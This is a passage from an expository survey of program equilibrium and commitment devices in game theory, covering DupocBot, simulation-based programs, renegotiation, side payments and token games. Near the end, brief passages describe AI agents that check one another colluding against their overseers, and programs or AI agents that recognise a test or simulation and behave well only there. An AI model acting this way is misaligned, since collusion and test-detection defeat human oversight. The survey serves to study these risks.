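CliqueBot cooperates only when both players submit exactly the same text. Cooper and colleagues point out that if someone from a different community writes a slightly different version, the two programs will defect against each other even though both players wanted to cooperate. Researchers have proposed two main ways to make programs respond to what another program does instead of how it is written.

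In the first approach, a program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Duclaux and colleagues study DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which Critch, Dennis and Russell introduced in 2022. DupocBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that will defect, so no opponent can exploit it.

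When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both find a proof and cooperate if k is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof that the other has found one. Let φ be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If φ has a short enough proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes φ true. The proof system can verify this reasoning. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can also prove φ. A version of his theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that the search will find a proof.

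Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in DupocBot gives CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. This small change makes the program easy to exploit. Duclaux and colleagues solve the open problem of how the two programs play each other. Their proof system treats the names of the two actions symmetrically, so making the same swap throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

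Proofs are much harder to find when the other program is opaque. Cooper and colleagues note that if it is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible.

The second approach is to run the other program, with a safeguard against endless loops. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain copies that cooperation, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.05, each player's program sets off an average of 19 nested simulations.

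This resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. It works on programs that nobody can interpret, and it treats programs that act the same way identically. Unlike DupocBot, it can lose a little to a defector. With ε = 0.05, it averages 0.95 against a program that always defects, while that program averages 1.2. The defector would do better by cooperating, which gives 3, and in this Prisoner's Dilemma mutual cooperation remains an equilibrium for any ε up to 1/3. With a larger ε, a player would gain by occasionally defecting, because the opponent would too often cooperate anyway.

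Simulation becomes harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε more on average. This exceeds one whenever ε is below 1/2, so the process may never end. Simulating only one randomly chosen opponent avoids this, but can leave a program unable to identify which opponent to punish.

Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which Players 2 and 3 each choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating gives all three players 3 points, while defecting gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can take 3 points from either of them and give them to the other, or do nothing. If Players 2 and 3 cooperate and Player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If Player 2 alone defects, it gets 11, or 8 after Player 1 takes 3 points from it, which is still more than the 6 from cooperating. To make defecting unprofitable for Player 2, Player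 3 must defect too, which lowers Player 2's payoff to 5. But if Player 1 simulates only Player 3 and sees it defect, it can't tell whether Player 3 is defecting unprovoked or punishing Player 2.

Their solution gives all the programs access to the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the programs several times, removing numbers from the start of the sequence so that every simulated program has a shorter count. The simulations must therefore end. Together they produce a history like that of a repeated game, and the program responds to that history. With shared random numbers, these programs can support any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than their threat point. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no simulation-based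 program of the kind they consider can support all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### A program that contains a utility function

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players know the default outcome, so they can write a program that specifies the action leading to a better one. The two countries in the Demand Game don't know what their commissions would do, so any outcome they write into a program might leave one of them worse off than the default.

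Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a command to the programming language. It tells a representative to play a particular subset game but doesn't tell it how to choose. In the Demand Game, each country can submit this program:

- if the other country's program is the same as this one, have the commission play the unarmed game in which a clash counts as −3;
- otherwise, play DM.

If both countries submit this program, the commissions play the safe Pareto improvement. If Country 1 submits something else, Country 2 sends its army to demand the desert. Country 1 can then get at most 0, by playing RM, instead of the 5 points that made cheating attractive.

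Their Theorem 1 generalises this example. Let Γˢ be an SPI on a game Γ, and suppose that the default gives each player an average of at least its threat point. Then some program equilibrium leads the representatives to play Γˢ. The proof uses a program like the one above, with the strategy that holds the deviator to its threat point in place of DM. For any player i that submits a different program,

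payoff from deviating ≤ vᵢ ≤ E[uᵢ(Π(Γ))] ≤ E[uᵢ(Π(Γˢ))],

where E is the average over the ways the representatives might play. The first inequality holds because the other players punish the deviation, and the second is the condition on the default. The third holds because an SPI never gives anyone less than the default. No player therefore gains by deviating. With more than two players, all the others act together to punish whoever deviates.

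The theorem places a condition on the default because threatening to hold a player to its threat point doesn't deter it from deviating if the agreement gives it even less. In the Demand Game the threat point is 0, and the default meets the condition if the commissions play the random equilibrium, which gives each country 0.75. If the commissions were certain to go to war, the default would be worth −3 and the condition would fail. But the program would still be an equilibrium, because it would replace the war with a clash of leaders worth 1. It is enough for the SPI itself to give each player at least its threat point, so the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary.

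The players may be unable to calculate their default averages but still have reason to think the condition holds. A representative that correctly predicts its opponents' strategies and plays a best response always gets at least the threat point. Only representatives that misjudge one another, such as two commissions that each expect the other to back down, can end up with less.

Oesterheld and Conitzer compare texts because this is the simplest method, and they say proofs or simulations could replace it. Contracts with human representatives could refer to one another in the same way, and software agents could use *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that anyone can check. The players could also sign one joint contract that takes effect only once everyone has signed.

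### Two jobs for two parts of the commitment

The programs in the Demand Game solve two separate problems. The comparison of texts makes the commitment conditional, so that neither country can exploit the other. The adopted utility function then determines how the commissions play once both countries have made the commitment. Some games pose only one of these problems:

| | Must the commitment be conditional? | Must the representatives still choose? |
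|---|---|---|
| **Simple Temptation Game** | No | No |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | Yes | No |
| **Complicated Temptation Game** | No | Yes |
| **Demand Game** | Yes | Yes |

Sen's and Raub's assurance preferences have to solve the first problem without a program, but the function in the Demand Game does not have to. That function makes a commission back down from a harmless clash, which the other country's commission could exploit if it had kept its true payoffs.

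But the program also makes mistakes more harmful. If the two countries' programs differ by one character, both play DM and fight a war, and each gets a payoff of −3. Both would have done better under the default, unless their commissions were certain to go to war.

They could avoid this by having the commission play the original game, instead of DM, whenever the texts don't match, so that a harmless difference would lead only to the default. This milder response would still deter cheating if the commission played the random equilibrium regardless of what the other country had done, since a cheater would average at most 0.75 instead of 1. But a commission that can see the other country has bound itself to DM would do best to play RM, which would give the cheater 2 and make cheating worthwhile.

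### Players who form beliefs about one another

DiGiovanni and colleagues build a theory around programs that fall back on the default. Their players hold probabilistic beliefs about which programs the others will submit, and each chooses the program with the highest expected payoff. These beliefs may be wrong, so the players don't have to reach a Nash equilibrium. They use a weaker concept, *subjective equilibrium*, in which each player's program is optimal given that player's beliefs.

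Mistaken beliefs can lead to bad results even when the programs can read each other perfectly. In the paper's example, two people have AI assistants that must agree on a time for a meeting:

| What the assistants choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose Slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both choose Slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both choose Slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **They choose different slots** | 0 | 0 |

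Suppose each player thinks the other will probably submit a program that asks for its player's favourite slot but gives way to any program that always insists on its own player's favourite. Each player then does best by submitting a program that always insists. Player 1's assistant chooses Slot 1, Player 2's chooses Slot 2, and the meeting does not take place.

A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary default program and a rule that replaces bad outcomes with better ones for both players. It works in four steps:

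1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
3. It checks whether both players' rules replace this outcome with the same Pareto improvement.
4. If they do, it plays its part of the improvement. If not, it plays what its default would have played.

If both assistants' rules replace every mismatch with Slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. These programs don't need adopted utility functions, because they can work out the default outcome and replace it directly. The countries in the Demand Game can't do this if their commissions decide only when play begins.

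A player might worry that showing a willingness to renegotiate would weaken its position. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming players are certain that, if the two programs don't end up renegotiating, the other program will respond to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the default program inside it. They consider this reasonable because, in these cases, the renegotiation program treats the other program just as its default would.

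Under this assumption, a player never loses by adding a renegotiation rule to the program it would otherwise submit. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or if the rules disagree, both programs play as they would have without the rule. If the rules agree, the outcome is at least as good for both. Players who prefer to renegotiate when their expected payoff is the same either way will therefore always use renegotiation programs.

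This argument holds the default programs fixed, but players may choose bolder defaults if they expect renegotiation to reduce the loss from a mismatch. In the meeting game, suppose a player can either insist on its own slot or accept the other's, and thinks the other will accept with probability y. Without renegotiation, insisting has an expected payoff of 3y and accepting has 1 − y, so the player insists if y is above 1/4. If every mismatch leads to Slot 3, insisting has an expected payoff of 1 + 2y and accepting always gives 1, so the player insists unless it is certain the other will insist. Two players who would have met in Slot 1, with payoffs of 3 and 1, might now both insist and end up in Slot 3 with 1 each. Neither would regret using renegotiation, given what the other did, but Player 1 would have been better off if renegotiation had not been available.

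### What renegotiation can guarantee

Renegotiation helps only if both players' rules select the same improvement, so players could disagree about which rule to use just as they disagreed about the original outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each program list the improvements it would accept, and this list can depend on the other player's program. If the two lists overlap, a shared rule selects an outcome from the overlap for which no other outcome there is better for both players. If they don't overlap, the programs play their defaults.

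The guarantee is based on each player's lowest payoff across all Pareto-optimal outcomes. The paper calls this pair of payoffs the *Pareto meet minimum*. In the meeting game, the Pareto-optimal outcomes have payoffs of (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the minimum is 1 for each player. Theorem 3 is that, under certain assumptions, every player considers a program that secures at least this payoff no worse than the one it would otherwise have submitted. If all players use such programs, they all get at least the minimum.

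Suppose the assistants would by default choose different slots and get nothing. Player 1 can add to its list every deal that gives Player 2 exactly 1 and Player 1 at least 1. None of these deals gives Player 2 more than the least it could get from a Pareto-optimal outcome, so Player 2 has little reason to become more demanding in response. Player 2 can add the equivalent deals to its list. Both lists then contain the deal that gives both players exactly 1, so the players can at least agree on Slot 3.

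If Player 1 also listed deals that gave Player 2 more than 1, Player 2 would have a reason to remove Player 1's favorite deals from its own list. This is why the argument doesn't establish more than the minimum. The paper's appendix confirms that players can't generally count on more. Whenever their interests partly conflict, some beliefs lead them to choose programs that don't improve on the minimum.

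The lists have to depend on the other player's program because a player might otherwise miss out on a better deal. If Player 1 always accepted a payoff of 1 each, the selection rule might choose that outcome even when Player 2 would have agreed to give Player 1 more. Player 1 can avoid this by accepting that outcome only from opponents who wouldn't have agreed to anything better.

The theorem also assumes that players can reach intermediate payoffs, for example through a shared lottery, and that adding acceptable deals never makes the selection rule's outcome worse for anyone. Its most debatable assumption is that a player is certain the others won't punish it for accepting these extra deals. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open which conditions might violate their assumptions about beliefs, and what happens when players move in turn, where agreeing to renegotiate might reveal private information.

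The guarantee is much stronger in some games than in others. In the earlier version of Chicken, the Pareto-optimal outcomes have payoffs of (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5), so each driver can count on at least 1 instead of risking −9 in a crash. In the Demand Game, it is also Pareto-optimal for an armed country to invade an unarmed one. The lowest payoff from a Pareto-optimal outcome is therefore −5, and a guarantee of −5 is useless to countries that most fear a war, where the payoff is −3.

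### Programs that can see only part of each other

All these results assume that programs can read each other completely. In practice, a player may be able to test another player's program without seeing how it works, or may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might have submitted. At one extreme, the distribution identifies the opponent's program exactly. At the other, it is the same whatever the opponent submits, so the game is equivalent to the original one.

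Programs don't work as commitments if players can deviate without detection. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program it submits, anything that program learns about the opponent, and any action, the player could have submitted another program that looks the same to the opponent but takes that action. If both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises, the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. This resembles Katz's result about hidden contracts.

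The result applies even if the players learn a lot about each other's programs, as long as they don't learn how the programs will act in the real game. For example, a player might test the other's program on a fixed set of inputs. If the program can recognise a test, it can behave well on those inputs and do whatever its owner wants in the real game. None of the unarmed outcomes in the Demand Game is a Nash equilibrium, so if each country can secretly substitute a program that arms, no reassuring signal about the programs will keep the countries disarmed.

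Duclaux and colleagues experimented with eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting a cooperator and −1 for being exploited. When the programs are fully visible to each other, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate; in the second, both always defect; and in the third, both cooperate 11 times in 18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit the program DupocBot with probability at least 1/9.

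They then varied how much information each program gets about its opponent, measured by the share of its uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. Each program cooperates if the probability that it would cooperate with its opponent, were it able to identify it, meets a threshold. At every threshold they tested from one half upwards, cooperation appears suddenly as the information increases. For example, with a threshold of 80% and information that reflects how the opponent behaves, every equilibrium leads to mutual defection when the information removes 47% of the uncertainty, but a fully cooperative equilibrium exists at 48%.

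The threshold is 14% for programs that require a probability of one half, and 100% for programs that require certainty. If the information reflects similarities in the programs' code instead of their behaviour, the threshold for a required probability of one half drops to 7%.

They also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. Every population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. None below it did, and most of those ended in mutual defection, though some kept cycling.

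These numbers depend on the eight programs and on an unsolved problem in logic: whether DupocBot can prove, within its length limit, that another program's search for a proof will fail. The answer affects how DupocBot plays against some of the others. The main results assume that it can't. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues are interested in these thresholds because cooperation between players can harm people outside the game. Some methods for overseeing AI systems have AI agents check one another's work. If each agent would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither did, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means colluding against their overseers. The overseers would then want to keep the agents' knowledge of each other below the threshold. Duclaux and colleagues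 expect the same effect in advanced language models but haven't yet tested for it.

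## Restricted actions, payments, simulation and token games as alternatives

A player's changed utility function is hard for others to check, because they can see actions and payments but not goals. Players have several other ways to change a game before it starts, which require different kinds of evidence.

| Device | What the player fixes in advance | What the others must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
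| **Adopted utility function** | The goals behind its choice | That these goals really determine the choice |
| **Restricted actions** | Which actions it will avoid | The action it takes |
| **Mixed commitment** | The probability of each action | A random device, or a long record of play |
| **Payments** | What it will pay after each outcome | The outcome and the payment |
| **Simulation** | The program that will act for it | That the program they simulate is the one that plays |
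| **Token game** | What it will do after each symbolic result | The symbolic result and the action that follows |

### Giving up actions

Giving up all actions but one has the same effect on the other players as making that action dominant. A player that keeps several actions also keeps its true payoffs for them, so giving up the rest is a safe Pareto improvement only if the remaining contest happens to correspond to the default one. In the Complicated Temptation Game it does not, because refraining changes how much Player 1 gains from matching on each project.

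In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example where it does match. Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the text, which benefits her whatever Bob does. Bob expects this, so he insists on a simple contract, which limits the damage but is less flexible. By default they play this game, with Alice choosing the row:

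| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 3, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 6 |
| **Medium** | 4, 3 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **High** | 6, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Alice promises all their friends that she won't use loopholes, and would lose more by breaking this promise than she could gain. Bob can then accept a complicated contract, and every number in the table rises by 1. The contest over demands is otherwise unchanged, so both gain however they would have played it. (With the published payoffs, Bob is exactly indifferent between the two types of contract once the loopholes are gone. For strict dominance, he needs some small cost of insisting on a simple one.)

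An adopted utility function can always reproduce the effect of a restriction by attaching a large penalty to the forbidden actions, and it can also change how a player ranks its remaining options, which a restriction can't do. But anyone who reads the finished contract can see whether Alice kept a promise to restrict her actions.

### Committing to probabilities

In the simple Temptation Game, suppose Player 1 binds itself to refrain with probability q, and Player 2 learns q but not the action. As before, Player 2 leaves access free if q is above 1/5. Player 1's average payoff is then 5 − q, and Player 2's is 1 + 3q.

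If Player 1 always refrains, both players get 4. If it refrains with probability q = 1/3, it averages about 4.67 and Player 2 averages 2, which is Player 2's default payoff. If q is only slightly above 1/5, Player 1 averages nearly 4.8, but Player 2 averages about 1.6. A mixed commitment is therefore a Pareto improvement when q is at least 1/3, but a selfish Player 1 would prefer a lower q.

No utility function over outcomes can make q = 1/3 the only equilibrium. If Player 1 refrains with probability 1/3, Player 2 strictly prefers to leave access free. Player 1 will then randomise only if its adopted function makes it indifferent between T and R when access is free. But then refraining with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 1 is just as good for Player 1, and Player 2 would still leave access free, so these are equilibria too. The earlier bonus on (R, C) did fix a probability, but it was always 1/5,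 because Player 2's payoffs determined it.

Mixed commitments are harder to check than commitments to one action, because a single theft is consistent with any q below 1. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) consider mixed commitments suitable when followers can observe the leader's long-run behaviour but not its current action. If Player 2 could see the action first, it would control access after every T, and Player 1 would gain nothing by randomising. In a single encounter, Player 1 could draw its action by a public lottery and keep the result sealed until Player 2 has acted.

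### Promising payments

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can't gain by changing only its own utility function, because the other player defects regardless. It can gain by offering a payment. Suppose Player 1 promises to pay Player 2 1.1 points if Player 2 cooperates. Player 1 still defects, since its own action doesn't affect what it owes. Against a defector, Player 2 now gets 1.1 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Player 1 ends up with 3.9 and Player 2 with 1.1. This is a strict Pareto improvement on the 1 each they get from mutual defection, though Player 1 gains far more.

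The promise changes both players' true payoffs. An adopted utility function changes only how its owner chooses, not anyone's true payoffs, so it can't change the behavior of an opponent whose best response is always the same. With the promise, however, Player 1 actually loses the 1.1 points, and the players need something they both value that one can give to the other.

Some promises of payment work without any payment being made. In the simple Temptation Game, Player 1 could promise to pay 1.1 points to Player 2 if Player 1 plays T. T would then give Player 1 −0.1 against C and 3.9 against F, while R gives 0 and 4. Player 1 therefore refrains, and Player 2 leaves access free. The promise resembles the bond that Player 1 could post with a third party, except that Player 2 would collect the money and so has a reason to enforce the promise.

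A payment can also repair a contest that no adopted function could. One example is the variant of the Complicated Temptation Game in which Player 2 gets 6 instead of 5 at (R2, F2). Player 2's gains from matching on Projects 1 and 2 are 1 and 3 in the default contest, but 1 and 4 after Player 1 refrains. If Player 1 promises to pay 1/3 of a point at (R1, F1), Player 2's gains become 4/3 and 4, which restores the ratio of one to three. Player 1 can give its own representative the same adopted function as before. Player 1 now gets about 4.67 instead of 5 at (R1, F1), still more than the 4 it would get at (T1, C1).

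### When both players can promise payments

Although one player can do a lot with payments, two players who can both offer them don't always reach an efficient outcome. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) shows this for players who can make binding offers before a game, with the amounts depending on what everyone does. Outcomes can be inefficient even with complete information and free contracting.

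Promised payments can go wrong in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player promises the other 2.1 points for cooperating. Cooperate is then dominant for both, the two payments cancel, and each player gets 3. But if Player 2 makes this promise, Player 1 does better by promising 1.1 points if Player 2 cooperates while Player 1 defects, and 10 points whenever Player 1 itself cooperates. Player 1 is then sure to defect, because cooperating would mean giving Player 2 10 points, and Player 2 cooperates for the 1.1 points. Player 1 gets 3.9 instead of 3, so the original pair of promises is not an equilibrium.

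*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the problem with an uneven version of Chicken. If only Player 2 goes straight, Player 1 gets 1 and Player 2 gets 2, which is the highest total. If only Player 1 goes straight, Player 1 gets 2 and Player 2 gets 0. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. Suppose Player 1 promises to pay Player 2 20 points if Player 2 alone goes straight. If Player 2 goes straight, swerving would then leave Player 1 with −19, which is worse than crashing, so going straight is dominant for Player 1. The apparently generous promise therefore has the same effect as throwing out the steering wheel, and Player 2 has to swerve.

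One remedy is for players to take turns making binding offers. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that, with two players, more of the efficient outcomes of a certain type are equilibria in this case than when the players make their offers simultaneously.

### Promises in small steps

Geffner and colleagues propose a different remedy, which limits how much anyone can promise at once. Their procedure repeats three steps:

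1. Each player adds new promises to pay other players or to burn utility, up to a fixed cap for each outcome.
2. Everyone sees the promises, and the payoffs change accordingly.
3. The players vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with the promises made so far.

Take this game, where Player 2 always prefers A:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

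By default both play A and get 0. The payoffs at (B, B) total 7, but Player 2 needs compensation. With a single round of promises, Player 1 would offer barely more than 1 at (B, B), just enough to make B Player 2's best response when Player 1 plays B. Player 2 would end up with about −2, which is worse than the default.

Now suppose the cap is 1 point per round. Player 1 promises 1 more point at (B, B) in each of six rounds, after which (B, B) gives 4 points to Player 1 and 3 to Player 2. If Player 1 stops early or promises anything else, the players end the procedure and play (A, A). This threat is credible because (A, A) remains an equilibrium throughout. Either player would lose 2 points by deviating alone from (A, A), and a single round of promises is too small to change that.

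Geffner and colleagues prove a general version for any Nash equilibrium of a finite game that satisfies a technical condition, which mainly excludes ties. If a division of the highest possible total payoff gives every player strictly more than this equilibrium does, then some cap allows the players to reach that division in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

Ties matter because they let a player destroy the fallback with one tiny promise, as in this game:

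| | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 7, 1 | 9, 2 | 5, 0 |
| **A** | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 5, 5 |

(A, A) is an equilibrium, and the players would like to move from there to (C, C), where their payoffs total 12. But when Player 2 plays A, Player 1 gets 5 from either A or B. Player 1 can therefore make B dominant for itself by promising to burn a small amount of utility at (A, A). It also promises to burn a small amount at (A, B), so that Player 2 can't profitably restore the tie. Player 1 then ends the procedure and gets 9 at (B, B), while Player 2 gets 2 instead of 5.

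Players who can burn utility but not transfer it can still reach any single outcome that is strictly better for everyone than the equilibrium they start from. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player could promise in every round to burn another 0.5 points if it defects against a cooperator. After five rounds, exploiting a cooperator is worth 2.5 instead of 5, so the best response to cooperation is to cooperate, which is worth 3. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so either player can return to it if the other deviates along the way. The players end up with the same ordering of outcomes as players with assurance preferences, but a player who exploited the other would actually lose the burned points.

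These results show what the players can reach, but other equilibria usually exist too. Geffner and colleagues consider this a limited problem in practice, because the players could agree in advance on a rule such as equal division of the gains. Anyone can also stop after the first small round, so a bad equilibrium can't be far from the original equilibria.

### Paying and committing to a strategy together

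A leader can also combine payments with a Stackelberg commitment. In their 2024 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld give a game in which the leader needs both. Each cell shows the leader's payoff first:

| Follower's action | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Bottom is dominant for the leader, and the follower replies with Middle, so the leader gets 0 and the follower gets 2. The leader would prefer the follower to play Left. If the leader plays Bottom, it has to pay the follower 2 points to make Left as attractive as Middle, which uses up its whole gain. If it commits to a mixed strategy without paying, the follower prefers Right to Left whenever there is any chance of Bottom.

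Suppose instead that the leader plays Top with probability 1/3 and promises to pay the follower 1 point at (Bottom, Left). The follower then expects 2/3 from each of its three actions. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, or the leader pays slightly more, the follower plays Left and the leader's expected payoff is 1/3. The follower's payoff falls from 2 to 2/3, so this commitment is better for the leader but is not a Pareto improvement.

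When the leader commits to a single action, making the follower choose a particular reply requires paying the difference between the follower's payoffs from its best alternative and from that reply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader that commits to defecting has to pay 1 point for cooperation and keeps 4, while a leader that commits to cooperating has to pay 2 and keeps 1.

With one follower, a computer can find the best combined commitment efficiently, even if the leader may randomise. With several followers who act simultaneously, the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. An efficient method does exist if the leader can send the followers signals that depend on the leader's action.

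### Letting the other player simulate

A player may be unable to bind itself but able to let others predict it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which only one player can learn exactly what the other will do, and must pay to do so. In program equilibrium, by contrast, each player's program can read the other's for free.

In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble split a $50,000 profit. If it isn't, Bobble takes all $150,000. Alice should trust Bobble only if the chance of theft is at most 1/5. But Bobble would steal if Alice were certain to trust it, so in equilibrium she walks away and neither gains anything.

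Bobble then shares enough of its source code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see whether it steals. In the new equilibrium, Bobble instructs its AI to steal 7% of the time. Checking saves Alice $100,000 in those cases, an average of $7,000, which equals the programmer's fee, so she is indifferent between checking and trusting blindly. She checks 5/6 of the time, which makes Bobble indifferent between stealing and being honest, since a 1/6 chance of $150,000 is worth the same as its honest share of $25,000. Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000.

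If the simulation cost $1,000, Alice would still run it 5/6 of the time, because that frequency depends only on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble would steal 1% of the time instead of 7%. The original equilibrium also remains, because if Alice is sure that Bobble will steal, she has no reason to pay for a simulation that will confirm it.

Kovařík and colleagues study a wide class of trust games in which both players would do strictly better than in any Nash equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit to a single action. They prove that, ties aside, simulation creates a new equilibrium in these games that is a strict Pareto improvement on every original one, if simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

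The simple Temptation Game belongs to this class if Player 2 can simulate Player 1 at a cost of c. In the new equilibrium, Player 1 steals with probability c, and Player 2 simulates 1/4 of the time and otherwise allows access without simulating. Player 1 averages 4 and Player 2 averages 4 − 3c. With c = 0.1, the result is nearly as good as with a changed utility function, though Player 1 still steals one time in ten. Player 2 does better than its default payoff of 2 only if c is below 2/3. If c is between 2/3 and 4/5, the equilibrium still exists, but Player 2 is worse off than if simulation were impossible.

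Player 1 doesn't have to change its goals for any of this, and Player 2 doesn't have to understand them. However, the ability to simulate can also do harm. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, in which the row player can simulate the column player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is dominant for the column player, and the row player gets 2 while the column player gets 1. If the row player is known to simulate, the column player can choose Right, knowing that the row player will predict this and reply with Up. The column player then gets 2 and the row player gets 1, because simulating has made the row player a follower.

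Simulation can even hurt both players if cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose two partners could earn 100 each from a business, and one of them would then protect its share with a password. If the other can cheaply simulate its partner choosing the password, it will steal the money, so the first partner refuses to start the business.

All these results assume a perfectly accurate simulation, but the simulated player might hand over false code or replace the code afterwards. An AI agent might also recognise that it is in a simulation and behave well only there. Kovařík and colleagues expect this to be harder to prevent as agents become more capable.

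### Commitments that others can check after play

Restrictions on actions and promises of payment have the practical advantage that if a player breaks one, the others can find out by watching what it does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call such commitments *ex post verifiable* and argue that almost any outside enforcement requires commitments of this kind, because a court can punish only a breach that somebody can detect.

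Verifying a representative's objective requires much more. In the Demand Game, everyone can see if a commission breaks the agreement by raising an army. But if it sends its leader to demand the desert, nobody can tell whether it followed its new instructions to fear a clash and took the risk anyway, or kept its true payoffs and so ignored the danger. To find out, the other country would need to see how the commission reached its decision.

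In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) distinguish devices that use cryptography to guarantee correct behaviour from devices that rely on monitoring and punishment. At the time, most real devices relied on punishment, which fails to prevent a breach that is worth more than the penalty. They cite incidents in which such exploits caused losses of $20 million. Cryptographic proofs could already cover a neural network the size of GPT-2, an early language model, but made it 10 to 20 times slower to run.

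Players can also use checkable commitments against each other. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) analyses two schemes for holding a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. In one, a seller who can commit through a smart contract can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of an item that arrived, and so lose the deposit.

### Token games

Alice's promise about loopholes worked because the contest that remained happened to match the default one. In a *token game*, the players construct a matching contest themselves. Each privately writes down a symbolic move, and they reveal the moves simultaneously. The moves have no meaning of their own, but the players have committed to taking particular actions in the real game for each combination of moves. If the agreement calls for choosing those actions at random, they can use a public coin toss.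 An observer who knows the agreement can check every step.

Self-interested players can choose the symbolic moves themselves, so they don't need representatives or new utility functions. But every player has to take part, whereas Player 1 could improve the Complicated Temptation Game alone.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's first example is a dispute between two countries over a newly navigable seaway. By default, both claim only the disputed part and play a game like Chicken. If one sends its navy and the other only makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second gets 0. Each gets 2 if both make announcements and −10 if both send their navies. If both countries claimed the whole seaway, one that sent its navy against an announcement would get 8 and the other would get −1. Their total of 7 is higher than any total in the default game, but neither country would claim the whole seaway of its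 own accord.

The token game uses that total. If one country writes "navy" and the other "announcement", they hold a lottery in which both claim everything. The country that wrote "navy" gets 8 with probability 2/3 and −1 otherwise, an average of 5. The other averages 2 instead of 0. With similar lotteries for the other results, every default payoff v becomes 0.6v + 2. The token game and the original game are isomorphic, so the countries should play them the same way. No result of the token game is worse on average for either country than the outcome it replaces.

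### Chicken with Concede

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players burn and transfer utility as well. They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Player 2 has a third action, Concede:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Swerve strictly dominates Concede, so Player 2 never concedes by default, and the drivers play ordinary Chicken. Changing utility functions can't provide a safe improvement here, because play would still end in one of these six cells, and for each of (5, 1), (1, 5) and (3, 3), no other cell is at least as good for both drivers. All three outcomes must therefore remain possible, which means the crash remains possible too.

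But conceding produces a total of 8, while the best total in ordinary Chicken is 6. If the drivers can transfer utility, they can use the extra 2 points in a token game:

| Symbolic moves | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| **Only Player 1 dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 3 |
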